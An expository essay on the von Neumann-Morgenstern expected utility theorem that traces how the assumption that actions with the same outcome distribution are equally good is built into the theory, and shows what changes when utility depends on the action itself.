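# Indifference between actions with the same outcome distribution: von Neumann and Morgenstern's assumption and the effects of relaxing it

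## What do the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms say, and what do they prove?

Expected utility theory is the standard account, in economics and philosophy, of how a rational person chooses when the outcome depends on chance. Each possible outcome has a utility, which is a number, and the person chooses the option with the highest expected utility, calculated by multiplying each outcome's utility by its probability and adding the products. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its modern foundation in 1944, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. They started from preferences rather than utilities, and proved that anyone whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximizing expected utility.

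The theory treats two actions as equally good whenever they lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities. This assumption, same-distribution indifference, is also called probabilistic equivalence or the reduction principle. It is easy to overlook because the usual list of axioms does not include it. A person who cares how an outcome comes about, or what the rejected option would have brought, may violate it, and then a utility function over outcomes does not account for all of that person's choices.

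### Actions, states, outcomes and lotteries

An action is something a person can choose to do. An outcome is a possible final result, described without mention of how it came about. A state is a way the world might turn out that, together with the action, determines the outcome. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a cook is deciding whether to crack one more egg into an omelette. The egg may be fresh or rotten (the states), and the cook may end up with a large omelette, a small one or a ruined one (the outcomes).

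Now take two free bets. Someone is about to toss a fair coin and roll a fair die. The coin bet pays £100 on heads and otherwise nothing; the die bet pays £100 on an even number and otherwise nothing. Together the coin and the die allow four states, each with probability 1/4:

| | heads, even | heads, odd | tails, even | tails, odd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coin bet | £100 | £100 | £0 | £0 |
| die bet | £100 | £0 | £100 | £0 |

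The coin bet and the die bet are different actions because they depend on different events, and in two of the four states one pays and the other does not. But each gives a 50% chance of £100 and a 50% chance of nothing. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, and it does not specify which event produces which prize. Each action induces a lottery, and these two induce the same one.

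Two lotteries can be mixed to form another lottery. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, takes two lotteries over three outcomes, one with probabilities 0.7, 0.3 and 0, the other with 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Mixing them with weights 0.6 and 0.4 gives the first outcome a probability of 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5, and the same calculation gives 0.3 and 0.2 for the other two. The mixture is the lottery with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, though one can picture it as a first draw that selects one of the original lotteries and a second draw that plays it out.

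### The four axioms

The axioms are conditions on a person's preferences among lotteries. Textbooks now list four, of which independence is the most disputed. Fishburn and Wakker recount in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (1995) that von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book never mentions independence, though the condition was implicit in its mathematical setup. Independence first appeared in print in 1950, in papers by Jacob Marschak and John Nash. Below, L, M and N are any lotteries, and a sure outcome counts as a lottery that gives it probability 1.

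*Completeness* requires that L is at least as good as M, M is at least as good as L, or both. Someone choosing between £40 in hand and the coin bet must prefer one or find them equally good, and can't find them incomparable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) questions whether anyone should be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Many philosophers therefore require only that a person's existing judgements could be extended to a complete ranking without breaking the other axioms.

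*Transitivity.* If L is at least as good as M, and M is at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N. The usual defence is the money pump argument. Suppose a person finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, but strictly prefers A to C. Starting with A, this person is willing to swap it for B, swap B for C, and then pay a little to get A back. Every trade agrees with the person's preferences, but they end up with A again and less money.

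*Continuity* requires that if L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then some mixture of L and N is as good as M. For example, if a person prefers £100 to £40 and £40 to nothing, then some chance of winning £100, and otherwise nothing, is as good to them as a certain £40. The standard objection is that many people say no chance of dying, however small, would be worth $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia article replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, despite the small risk of being killed.

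Continuity rules out a strict order of priorities, such as ranking lotteries by the chance of survival and using money only to break ties. Someone with these preferences would never be indifferent between "alive with nothing" and a gamble between "alive with $10" and "dead", because any risk of death makes the gamble worse, and with no risk it is better. Bauch (2024), in *Independence and indifferent points imply continuity*, proved that with three outcomes, and given the other axioms, a single tie between two different lotteries is enough to guarantee continuity.

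Under the *independence* axiom, L is at least as good as M exactly when a mixture of L with N is at least as good as a mixture of M with N in the same proportion. Someone who prefers tea to coffee also prefers "tea on heads, water on tails" to "coffee on heads, water on tails". As Fishburn presents the reasoning in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory* (1988), both mixtures lead to N with the same probability, and a person who gets N is equally well off either way, so the choice between the mixtures depends only on the difference between L and M.

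Many people violate the independence axiom, though it is hard to reject in the abstract. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known example in the early 1950s. In one version, a ticket is drawn from 100 numbered tickets, and people make two choices. The first is between $2,400 for certain and a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many people take the certain $2,400. The second is between a gamble in which 34 tickets pay $2,400 and one in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, with the rest paying nothing in each. Here many people choose the chance of $2,500. The second choice differs from the first only because the same 66 tickets now pay nothing instead of $2,400 in both options. Independence implies that a change common to both options cannot reverse a preference.

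Allais's pattern violates the independence axiom but is consistent with same-distribution indifference. A person can choose this way and still not care whether a bet is decided by a coin or by a die with the same odds.

### The theorem

Write p(x) for the probability that lottery L gives outcome x, and q(x) for the probability that M gives it. Let the set of outcomes be finite. Then a person's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, which assigns a number to each outcome, such that

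L is at least as good as M exactly when Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x).

The sum on each side is the lottery's expected utility. The "if and only if" means that anyone who satisfies the axioms ranks lotteries by the expected value of some u, and anyone who ranks lotteries that way satisfies the axioms. So no choice of u can fit the preferences of a person who breaks even one axiom, as in Allais's case. Li has written the proof in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer checks every step.

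The theorem also shows that u is unique up to a positive affine transformation. This means that if u represents a person's preferences, then so does a·u + b, for any positive number a and any number b, and no other function does. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way, since multiplying a Celsius reading by 9/5 and adding 32 gives the same temperature in Fahrenheit. The zero and the size of the unit are conventions, but ratios between differences are the same on every such scale.

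The proof constructs u, which can be illustrated with three outcomes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, someone choosing a holiday likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Set u(Cardiff) = 1 and u(Amsterdam) = 0. By continuity, this person finds some gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam exactly as good as Bangkok. If that gamble has a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, then u(Bangkok) = 3/4.

We can use these numbers to rank lotteries the person has never thought about. Suppose P gives a 20% chance of Cardiff, 60% of Bangkok and 20% of Amsterdam, and Q gives a 70% chance of Cardiff and 30% of Amsterdam.

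- P has expected utility 0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.65.
- Q has expected utility 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.70.

So Q is better, and this can also be shown directly from the axioms. Bangkok is exactly as good as a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, so by independence, replacing Bangkok with that gamble in P makes P neither better nor worse. P then offers only Cardiff and Amsterdam, and its chance of Cardiff is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.65. Q's chance of Cardiff is 0.70. Fishburn derives from the axioms that, between two lotteries over the same two outcomes, the one with the larger chance of the better outcome is always preferable, so Q is preferable to P. On this scale, a lottery's expected utility is the chance of the best outcome in an equally good gamble between the best and worst outcomes.

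Rescaling by 4u + 1 makes the three cities worth 5, 4 and 1. P now scores 3.6 and Q scores 3.8, so Q still ranks higher. A transformation that only keeps the cities in order can reverse the ranking of P and Q. For example, taking square roots of the original numbers raises Bangkok to about 0.87 and leaves the other two cities unchanged, so P scores about 0.72 and Q scores 0.70.

### What the utility numbers mean

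Before 1944, the word "utility" had long meant satisfaction, and Fishburn attributes part of the early confusion about the theory to that. In the older approach, which goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in the eighteenth century, one first measures how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another and then takes expectations of that measure. Von Neumann and Morgenstern instead start with the person's choices among lotteries and define u as whatever set of numbers fits them.

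The two procedures can give different numbers for the same person. In Fishburn's illustration, someone judges $40 to be midway in strength of preference between nothing and $100, so going from nothing to $40 matters as much to them as going from $40 to $100. The same person might well find $30 for certain exactly as good as a 50-50 gamble between nothing and $100. If nothing is worth 0 and $100 is worth 1, the strength-of-preference measure assigns 1/2 to $40, while the von Neumann-Morgenstern function assigns 1/2 to $30. No change of zero and unit turns one scale into the other, and they imply different choices. This person would take $35 for certain over the gamble, but the gamble has the higher expected value on the strength-of-preference measure.

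For the same reason, u cannot show that one person gains more than another. Two people have the same u if they rank the three cities alike and are both indifferent between Bangkok and a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, even if one loves Cardiff and the other only dislikes it less than the other two cities.

Theorists disagree about whether u nonetheless corresponds to something real. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some, including Allais, hold that it corresponds to a quantity such as strength of desire, while others, including many contemporary economists, regard it as only a convenient way to represent preferences. The theorem is compatible with both views because its premises and conclusion concern only which lotteries a person prefers to which others.

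### Stochastic dominance

Some comparisons between lotteries need no knowledge of u beyond the order of the outcomes. A 60% chance of £100 is better than a 50% chance of £100 for anyone who likes money, because it moves probability from a worse outcome to a better one and changes nothing else. Stochastic dominance is the general form of this idea. By the definition in *Betting on Bets* (2026), a lottery X dominates a lottery Y (in the first order, the only kind needed here) if, for every level z,

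the probability that X yields z or less ≤ the probability that Y yields z or less.

X first-order stochastically dominates Y if, for every level, X is no more likely than Y to end at or below it. This holds exactly when the expected utility of X is at least that of Y for every increasing u for which the expectations exist. The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) links the concept's popularity in economics to the fact that an upward shift in a lottery, in this sense, makes every expected-utility maximiser who prefers more to less better off, whatever their other tastes.

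In many pairs of lotteries, neither dominates the other. The coin bet has a higher average payout than £40 for certain, but it also has a greater chance of paying less than £40, so neither option dominates and the choice depends on the person's u. Preferences respect stochastic dominance if moving probability from a worse outcome to a better one always improves a lottery. This requirement is much weaker than the four axioms together. It also cannot distinguish the coin bet from the die bet, because it considers only the probabilities of outcomes and the two bets have the same probabilities of the same payouts.

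### From lotteries to actions

People choose actions, such as betting, insuring a house or climbing a mountain, rather than lotteries themselves, and often nobody can tell them the probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a mountaineer who must decide whether to attempt a summit, based only on some weather statistics and how much she trusts them. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage addressed this difficulty with a theory about preferences over functions from states to outcomes, like the rows of the table above. The theory derives both a person's probabilities and their utilities from these preferences.

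Even when the probabilities are clear, the four axioms alone don't require indifference between actions with the same outcome distribution. Suppose someone would give up £1 to have the coin bet instead of the die bet. The axioms, read as conditions on lotteries, don't forbid this, because both bets are the same lottery, a 50% chance of £100, and a preference between them cannot be stated in terms of lotteries. Applying the ranking of lotteries to actions requires a further premise, that an action is exactly as good as the lottery it induces.

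## Where does the theory assume that only the distribution matters?

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's assumption that only the distribution matters is implicit in the objects that their axioms rank, and in a rule for combining those objects that looks like mere arithmetic. They do not list it as an axiom. They also leave the independence axiom unstated, but they assume it at a different step in the same few pages, and the two assumptions are easy to confuse.

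### The axioms of 1944

The axioms in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* concern entities u, v, w that von Neumann and Morgenstern call utilities, although they are not yet numbers. They write u > v when u is preferable to v. Two entities and a probability α also combine into a third entity, αu + (1 − α)v, which stands for getting u with probability α and v otherwise. They compare this to finding the centre of gravity of two masses, which makes sense even though adding the masses' positions does not. They want to assign numbers to the entities so that preferable entities have larger numbers and the number of a combination is the weighted average of the numbers of its parts.

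There are three groups of axioms. Group 3:A makes preference a complete and transitive ordering. Group 3:B connects the ordering with combination. If v is preferable to u, for instance, then any chance of getting v instead of u is preferable to u alone, and a small enough chance of something extreme never overturns a strict preference. Group 3:C, the "algebra of combining", has two rules:

- 3:C:a. αu + (1 − α)v = (1 − α)v + αu
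- 3:C:b. α(βu + (1 − β)v) + (1 − α)v = γu + (1 − γ)v, where γ = αβ

Suppose u is £100, v is nothing, and α and β are both 1/2. The left side of 3:C:b is then a game with up to two coin tosses. Tails on the first toss ends the game with nothing. Heads leads to a second toss, which pays £100 on heads and nothing on tails. The right side is a single draw with a 1/4 chance of £100, such as drawing a spade from a full pack of cards. The rule has an equals sign, so the two games are the same entity.

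Von Neumann and Morgenstern defend 3:C:a by saying that u and v are alternatives, only one of which will happen, so the order in which one names them is irrelevant. They say the same of 3:C:b, and a footnote adds that multiplying the probabilities is the correct arithmetic for two successive steps. But they are less sure about 3:C:b, which they suspect has "a deeper significance" because it comes closer than any other axiom to ruling out a liking or dislike for gambling itself.

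As it stands, 3:C:b covers only compounds in which the same v appears at both steps. The other axioms extend it to all compounds. Write ν(u) for the number assigned to u. Since the number of a combination is a weighted average, the two-step combination α(βu + (1 − β)v) + (1 − α)w has the number

αβν(u) + α(1 − β)ν(v) + (1 − α)ν(w).

Any other sequence of draws with the same final probabilities has the same number. Two entities with the same number must be the same entity, because under 3:A one of any two distinct entities is preferable to the other. So it can never matter how many stages there are or what order they come in.

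The coin bet and the die bet are equally good even without any of this. If u is £100 and v is nothing, both bets are ½u + ½v. That expression contains two entities and a probability but not the device that generates the probability, so no axiom about these entities could imply a difference between the two bets. Indifference between one-stage bets with the same distribution is therefore built into the notation, and 3:C:b extends it to bets with several stages.

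This was a natural choice in a book about games. Fishburn points out that the probabilities there mostly describe mixed strategies, in which a player lets a random device select a move, and that one can imagine a separate device for each strategy. Later presentations make the step more openly but rarely discuss it at length. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain that acts are lotteries in von Neumann and Morgenstern's formulation. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* mentions in a note that the theorem also needs assumptions about reducing complex prospects.

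### How independence came in unstated

Fishburn and Wakker identify each of the entities u and v with an indifference class, the set of all lotteries that a person finds equally good, rather than with a number or a single lottery. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not say this explicitly, and in Fishburn's account it became clear only in 1947, when the second edition included their proof.

Merging equally good lotteries is a different step from merging the coin bet with the die bet. Suppose someone finds £40 for certain exactly as good as a 50% chance of £100. These two lotteries have different distributions, but the theory treats them as one utility, u, because they are equally good. Now combine u in equal proportions with v, the utility of getting nothing. The result is a 50% chance of £40 if we take u as the certain £40, and a 25% chance of £100 if we take it as the gamble. Because ½u +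 ½v is a single utility, the person must find these two results equally good as well. This is the independence axiom applied to indifference. Someone who valued the £40 partly because it was certain may well not find the two results equally good, since the £40 now depends on a coin toss.

Fishburn and Wakker explain the gap by comparing utility with mass. The mass of two objects joined together is the sum of their masses. This makes sense only because swapping one object for another of equal mass never changes the total, which is an empirical fact. The corresponding claim about lotteries is that swapping one lottery for an equally good one never changes how good a mixture is, and many experiments contradict it. Fishburn and Wakker trace the hidden independence condition to the sentence in which von Neumann and Morgenstern move from lotteries to utilities. After saying that people can combine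 imagined events with probabilities, von Neumann and Morgenstern write, "And therefore the same must be assumed for the utilities attached to them".

Norman Dalkey, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, seems to have been the first to notice this assumption. In a little-noticed 1949 paper, he interpreted utilities as indifference classes and observed that this requires a further axiom, which says that if A and B have the same utility, then "A with probability α, otherwise C" must have the same utility as "B with probability α, otherwise C". The French economist Edmond Malinvaud published the first explanation in 1952. Von Neumann and Morgenstern replied in the preface to their 1953 edition that their discussion of natural operations covered the "relevant substrate" of the independence axiom, but they still did not state the axiom.

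In the meantime the omission had misled Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage, who claimed in 1948 that two of the conditions in group 3:B were enough to derive expected utility. Applied to lotteries, these conditions only require that if one lottery is preferred to another, a mixture of the two ranks between them. They do not restrict how the two lotteries compare after each is mixed with a third. Paul Samuelson convinced Savage of the error by letter in 1950.

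Economists fixed this part of the theory by treating lotteries, rather than utilities, as the things people rank. They then had to state independence as a separate axiom, which critics such as Allais could attack. The revised theory still did not distinguish actions from lotteries.

### Why expected utility implies the indifference

Let f be an action that gives the outcome f(s) in state s, and let μ(s) be the probability of that state. The action's expected utility is

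Σ μ(s)u(f(s)), summed over states.

Now collect all the states in which f gives the same outcome x, and call their total probability P(x). The sum becomes

Σ P(x)u(x), summed over outcomes.

The action now appears only through the probabilities P(x). For the coin bet, the first sum is ¼u(£100) + ¼u(£100) + ¼u(£0) + ¼u(£0). For the die bet, it has the same four terms in a different order, so the totals are equal for every function u on amounts of money. A person who strictly prefers the coin bet therefore does not maximise the expectation of any such function.

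Deriving the formula also relies partly on same-distribution indifference. Fishburn and Wakker show this by starting from the sure-thing principle, the best-known axiom of Savage's theory, in which people rank actions. Under this principle, a preference between two actions does not depend on the states in which both give the same outcome. In their example, one bet on a three-horse race pays $3, $0 or $7, depending on whether horse 1, 2 or 3 wins, and another pays $3, $1 or $5. If both bets paid $4 instead of $3 when horse 1 wins, the preference between them should stay the same.

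Given at least three events that can affect preferences, and standard conditions on ordering and continuity, the sure-thing principle is equivalent to an additive formula. There is a separate value function for each event, and the value of an action that gives outcomes x₁, ..., xₙ in events 1 to n is

V₁(x₁) + V₂(x₂) + ... + Vₙ(xₙ).

Adding up a separate contribution from each state is more general than expected utility. For example, suppose a person whose favourite colour is red bets on a draw from a bag with one red, one white and one blue ball. Each pound won on red adds 3 to the value of a bet, and each pound won on white or blue adds 2. The person's preferences satisfy the sure-thing principle, since the contributions of the three colours are separate. But they prefer a bet that pays £100 on red to one that pays £100 on white, although both give a one-in-three chance of £100.

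Fishburn and Wakker then add the assumption that actions are equally good if they generate the same lottery. (They also assume that every event can be split into less probable ones, so that actions can produce any lottery.) Take a bet that pays x on red and y on white, and swap the two payments. With equally likely colours the lottery stays the same, so the value must too:

V₁(x) + V₂(y) = V₁(y) + V₂(x).

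Rearranging gives V₁(x) − V₁(y) = V₂(x) − V₂(y). The difference in value between any two outcomes is therefore the same on red as on white, which rules out the person with a favourite colour. The functions V₁, V₂ and V₃ can differ only by constants, so a single function u can replace them. Expected utility follows for equally likely events, and continuity extends it to other probabilities. Without same-distribution indifference, a person might need a different value function for each event.

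### Rankings that keep the indifference but break independence

Expected utility implies indifference between actions with the same outcome distribution, but the converse is false. Any rule that evaluates an action only by its outcome probabilities must treat the coin bet and the die bet alike, and many such rules do not maximize expected utility.

One rule ranks lotteries by their median, taken here as the smallest amount such that the chance of getting that amount or less is at least 50%. A 60% chance of £100, and otherwise nothing, has a median of £100, so it ranks above £40 for certain. If each option is played with only an 80% chance, and otherwise pays nothing, the gamble becomes a 48% chance of £100, with a median of zero. The certain £40 becomes an 80% chance of £40, with a median of £40. This reverses the ranking, which violates independence.

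The median is a crude rule that also violates continuity, since a gamble between £100 and nothing has a median of either £100 or zero and can never be exactly as good as £40. Rank-dependent utility, which John Quiggin introduced in 1982, has no such defect. It replaces probabilities with weights that depend on how an outcome ranks among the possible outcomes. Let w be a continuous, increasing function with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1. The weight of an outcome is then

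w(probability of that outcome or a better one) − w(probability of a better one),

and the value of a lottery is the sum of its utilities multiplied by these weights. If w(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility.

Take w(p) = p^1.2 and let the utility of money be the number of dollars. The gamble in Allais's first choice pays $2,500 with probability 0.33 and $2,400 with probability 0.66. The weight of $2,500 is 0.33^1.2, or about 0.264. The weight of $2,400 is 0.99^1.2 − 0.33^1.2, or about 0.724. Multiplying and adding gives a value of roughly 2,398. The same method gives the other values:

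| Option | Rank-dependent value |
|---|---|
| $2,400 for certain | 2,400 |
| 33% chance of $2,500, 66% chance of $2,400 | 2,398 |
| 34% chance of $2,400 | 658 |
| 33% chance of $2,500 | 661 |

These values produce Allais's pattern, so this person violates independence. The person still respects stochastic dominance, because w is increasing, and is indifferent between actions with the same outcome distribution, because only probabilities enter the calculation.

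Allais, one of the most prominent critics of expected utility, also assumed that only the distribution matters. According to Fishburn, he adopts the reduction of actions to their distributions as a basic axiom, along with stochastic dominance, but rejects independence.

### Does independence imply reduction?

If lotteries are probability distributions, as in the modern theorem, a lottery run in several stages is the same object as the one-stage lottery with the same final probabilities. The assumption that the two are equally good, called the reduction of compound lotteries, then holds by definition and doesn't depend on the independence axiom. Writers on decision theory often say that independence implies reduction, which is understandable because people usually defend independence by picturing a mixture as a two-stage game.

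Let p(x) and q(x) be the probabilities that two lotteries give to an outcome x. Mix them with weights b and 1 − b, and then mix the result with q again, with weights a and 1 − a. The probability of x is now

a[b·p(x) + (1 − b)·q(x)] + (1 − a)·q(x) = ab·p(x) + (1 − ab)·q(x).

The right side is the single mixture with weights ab and 1 − ab. The equation is rule 3:C:b, and here it follows from basic algebra. The compound lottery and the one-stage lottery are the same list of probabilities, so any preference relation in which each option is as good as itself ranks them equally. Even the median ranking, which violates independence, does so.

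Computer-checked proofs make the order of the argument easy to see because every assumption has to be written down. In *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026) prove the theorem in Isabelle, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. They define a mixture as a two-step process in which a random yes-or-no draw selects one of two lotteries. But the result is just a function that gives each outcome its probability, so it keeps no record of the draw. They prove the equation above as a lemma, along with a similar one that corresponds to 3:C:a, before they introduce preferences. Independence is a separate condition on those preferences. Li follows the same order in Lean, defining mixtures outcome by outcome before introducing any preference relation, and adding independence later as an axiom.

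Axiom 3:C:b has more content in von Neumann and Morgenstern's own system, because their entities are abstract and are not defined as distributions. Without 3:C:b, two coin tosses and the draw of a spade could be different entities, one preferable to the other. In their footnote about correct arithmetic, they explain how to calculate the final probability, but not why a person should care only about that probability.

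We can ask whether a person reduces compound lotteries only if we represent the lotteries with their stages separate, as in the axioms for two-stage lotteries that Uzi Segal published in 1990. Reduction is weaker than same-distribution indifference. Anyone who is indifferent between all actions with the same final distribution must also ignore stages, but a person who multiplies through the probabilities of any series of coin tosses, and doesn't care how many tosses there are, may still prefer coins to dice.

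### Explicit versions of the assumption

Some later authors did state the assumption as a postulate. The economist John Harsanyi called it probabilistic equivalence. In his version, it makes no difference which events the prizes depend on, as long as their probabilities are the same. Harsanyi (1978), in *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics*, found some of the axioms in earlier derivations of expected utility intuitively questionable. He held that probabilistic equivalence and the sure-thing principle, together with two basic axioms of probability, are enough, and that the first two are compelling for serious policy decisions. They have similar roles in Fishburn and Wakker's derivation, where the sure-thing principle separates the contributions of different events and same-distribution indifference makes the events interchangeable.

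Fishburn states the assumption as the reduction principle, under which it is enough to describe each risky option "in terms of its probability distribution over potential outcomes" when comparing them. He traces it to the basic formulation of the theory, in Bernoulli as well as in von Neumann and Morgenstern. He points out that if the principle holds, it cannot matter whether two options depend on the same coin or on separate coins. He finds the principle essential when the options are statistically independent, but less convincing when they depend on the same events.

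He also distinguishes it from what the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman call invariance, the principle that preferences should not depend on how someone describes a choice. In their example, people choose between two treatment programmes for 600 patients, and many reverse their preference when the description changes from lives saved to lives lost. The programmes themselves stay the same, including the source of the probabilities. A person who prefers the coin bet to the die bet need not be making this kind of mistake, because the two bets pay in different circumstances.

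A weaker condition requires indifference only between actions that give the same outcome in every state. In *Mixed Extensions of Decision Problems under Uncertainty*, Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2013) call a person who meets this condition consequentialist. Savage built it into his theory much as von Neumann and Morgenstern built in theirs. If two acts had the same consequences in every state, he saw "no point in considering them two different acts at all". The coin bet and the die bet pay differently in two of the four states, so a consequentialist in this sense may prefer either.

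Battigalli and colleagues extend the condition to mixed actions, in which a person lets a random device choose what to do. Two mixed actions must be equally good if, in every state, they give the same distribution of outcomes. Same-distribution indifference implies this whenever the states have probabilities, because two actions with the same distribution in every state also have the same overall distribution. The extended condition doesn't imply same-distribution indifference, because two actions can have the same overall distribution but different distributions in particular states.

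The difference matters in a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn contains 100 balls, black and white in unknown proportion. A person can bet $100 on white, on black, or on the toss of a fair coin. Many people are indifferent between the two colours but strictly prefer the coin. In 1961 Howard Raiffa proposed tossing the coin first, then betting on white if it lands heads and on black if it lands tails. This gamble wins on heads if the ball drawn is white and on tails if it is black. In both states the chance of winning is 1/2, the same as in the coin bet, so the state-by-state condition makes Raiffa's gamble and the coin bet equally good.

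It does not determine how either of them compares with a bet on white, which wins if the ball is white and loses if it is black. A person can therefore prefer the coin to the urn without violating it. Same-distribution indifference is stricter because it requires anyone who thinks white and black equally likely to find all four bets equally good, since each gives a 50% chance of $100.

Even the state-by-state condition leaves out some facts about how an outcome comes about, such as whether the coin toss in Raiffa's gamble happens before or after the draw from the urn. Battigalli and colleagues argue that the order doesn't matter if the person is committed to whatever the coin selects, and their framework cannot represent a preference for one order over the other. Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann, whose 1963 theory has separate random draws before and after the state becomes known, had to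 assume explicitly that the order makes no difference.

The condition also leaves out the action itself. Battigalli and colleagues give the example of an investor choosing between two portfolios that contain different assets but pay the same amount in every state. A consequentialist is indifferent between them, which they consider reasonable for someone who treats actions only as means to an end. An investor who objects to owning shares in a tobacco company could still strictly prefer one portfolio to the other.

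## What does the utility function become when the action itself can matter?

If a person may care about the action as well as its results, utility belongs to an action and an outcome together. Write u(a, x) for the utility of getting outcome x through action a. If a gives outcome x with probability p(x), its value is

Σ p(x)u(a, x).

This is still an expected utility, but each action now has its own utility function. The formula follows from axioms close to von Neumann and Morgenstern's, applied to action-lottery pairs instead of to lotteries alone.

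### Pairs of actions and lotteries

The pair (a, p) means taking action a when it induces lottery p. Two such pairs are "lie, with a 55% chance of £100" and "tell the truth, with a 45% chance of £100". O'Callaghan, in *Context and Decision*, gives the example of a planner who may face a flood and can either order an evacuation or do nothing. The planner must be willing to compare, for instance, evacuating when the probability of a flood is 1/2 with doing nothing when it is 1/4. Here p gives the probabilities of states rather than outcomes, but the mathematics is the same.

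Two pairs of an action and an outcome distribution can be mixed if they have the same action. For example, an equal mixture of lying with a 20% chance of £100 and lying with a 60% chance of £100 is lying with a 40% chance of £100. Lying and telling the truth can't be mixed here, because letting a coin decide whether to lie would be a third action.

O'Callaghan considers this restriction an advantage. If we instead applied the original theorem to every combination of an action and a state, the planner would have to rank some strange lotteries. One of them gives probability 1/2 to "do nothing, no flood", 1/4 to "do nothing, flood" and 1/4 to "evacuate, no flood". In this lottery the planner evacuates with probability 1/4 and a flood comes with probability 1/4, so if the two were independent, the planner would evacuate during a flood with probability 1/16. The lottery gives that combination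 probability 0, so it could arise only if the planner's choice were correlated with the weather.

### From separate scales to a single scale

If a person's preferences among the pairs (lie, p) satisfy the four axioms, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives a function u(lie, x) whose expected value ranks those pairs. The same reasoning gives a function u(truth, x) for telling the truth. But each function has its own zero and unit, so their values can't be compared with each other. If u(lie, £100) is 5 and u(truth, £100) is 1, it doesn't follow that the person would rather lie and get £100 than tell the truth and get £100.

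Requiring a complete, transitive and continuous ranking of all the pairs does not solve this problem. Suppose the only outcomes are £100 and nothing, and a person finds lying with a chance p of £100 as good as telling the truth with a chance p². This person doesn't mind lying when the result is certain, but finds a lie with a 50% chance of £100 only as good as the truth with a 25% chance. Within each action, they prefer a larger chance of £100, which satisfies independence. Yet no choice of u(truth, x) and u(lie, x) makes the expected-value formula fit all their comparisons.

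O'Callaghan rules this out with an axiom called congruent betweenness, which requires mixing to preserve comparisons across actions. Write ~ for "is exactly as good as". The axiom says that

if (a, p) ~ (b, q) and (a, p′) ~ (b, q′), then (a, ½p + ½p′) ~ (b, ½q + ½q′).

The person above violates the axiom. They find lying as good as telling the truth when both are sure to pay nothing, and also when both are sure to pay £100. The axiom then requires them to find the two equally good when both have a 50% chance of paying £100, but they do not.

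Independence within an action is the special case in which a and b are the same action and p′ and q′ are the same lottery. The usual argument for independence also supports the full axiom, since a and b are equally good whichever way a coin toss between the two comparisons lands. Someone can reject that argument if their feelings about a lie depend on the overall odds.

Karni and Safra (2000), in *An extension of a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern*, had already extended the theorem to cases in which some mixtures do not exist. Their constrained independence condition applies when a pair (a, p) is as good as (b, q). If a lottery is mixed into p and another into q, in the same proportion, the resulting pairs must be ranked in the same order as a paired with the first added lottery and b paired with the second. O'Callaghan (2018), in *Axioms for measuring utility on partial mixture sets*,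 points out more generally that when some mixtures are missing, the usual axioms must be stronger to compensate.

Congruent betweenness makes it possible to join the scales. Let u(truth, £0) = 0 and u(truth, £100) = 1, so that telling the truth with a chance p of £100 has value p. Now suppose a person makes two comparisons between lying and telling the truth:

- Lying with £100 for certain is as good as telling the truth with a 90% chance of £100.
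- Lying with a 10% chance of £100 is as good as telling the truth and getting nothing.

On the truth scale, lying is therefore worth 0.9 when the chance of £100 is 1, and 0 when the chance is 0.1. The value of lying is an expected utility, so it rises in a straight line with the chance p of £100 and must equal p − 0.1. This gives u(lie, £0) = −0.1 and u(lie, £100) = 0.9. The axiom guarantees that the scales also agree between these two points. Halfway between them, for example, lying with a 55% chance of £100 must be as good as telling the truth with a 45% chance.

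The same method can link a third action to the truth scale through lying, even if every pair containing the third action is worse than every pair containing the truth. O'Callaghan proves that, with finitely many actions and outcomes, a complete, transitive and continuous ranking satisfies congruent betweenness exactly when Σ p(x)u(a, x) represents it.

The utility scales for two actions cannot always be joined. Suppose the largest prize is £100 and a person would rather tell the truth for nothing than lie for £100. Telling the truth then ranks above lying, whatever the prizes. If the utility difference between nothing and £100 is 1, the person's choices imply only that the utility lost by lying is more than 1. A loss of 2 fits them as well as a loss of 50. O'Callaghan compares this to seeing that an adult is heavier than a toddler without weighing them. If lying for £100 is exactly as good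 as telling the truth for nothing, the two scales share one level, but a single shared level does not fix the size of the unit.

### When the action changes only the scale

The general formula allows an action to change which outcomes a person prefers. Someone may prefer a thank-you card to £5 after helping a neighbour move house, but prefer £5 to a card after a paid shift, so no single ranking of outcomes covers both cases.

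Now suppose that every action ranks lotteries alike. The functions u(a, x) for different actions then represent the same preferences among lotteries, so by the uniqueness part of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem they are positive affine transformations of one function u:

u(a, x) = k(a)u(x) + c(a), where k(a) is positive.

The value of taking action a with lottery p is k(a) times the expected utility of p, plus c(a).

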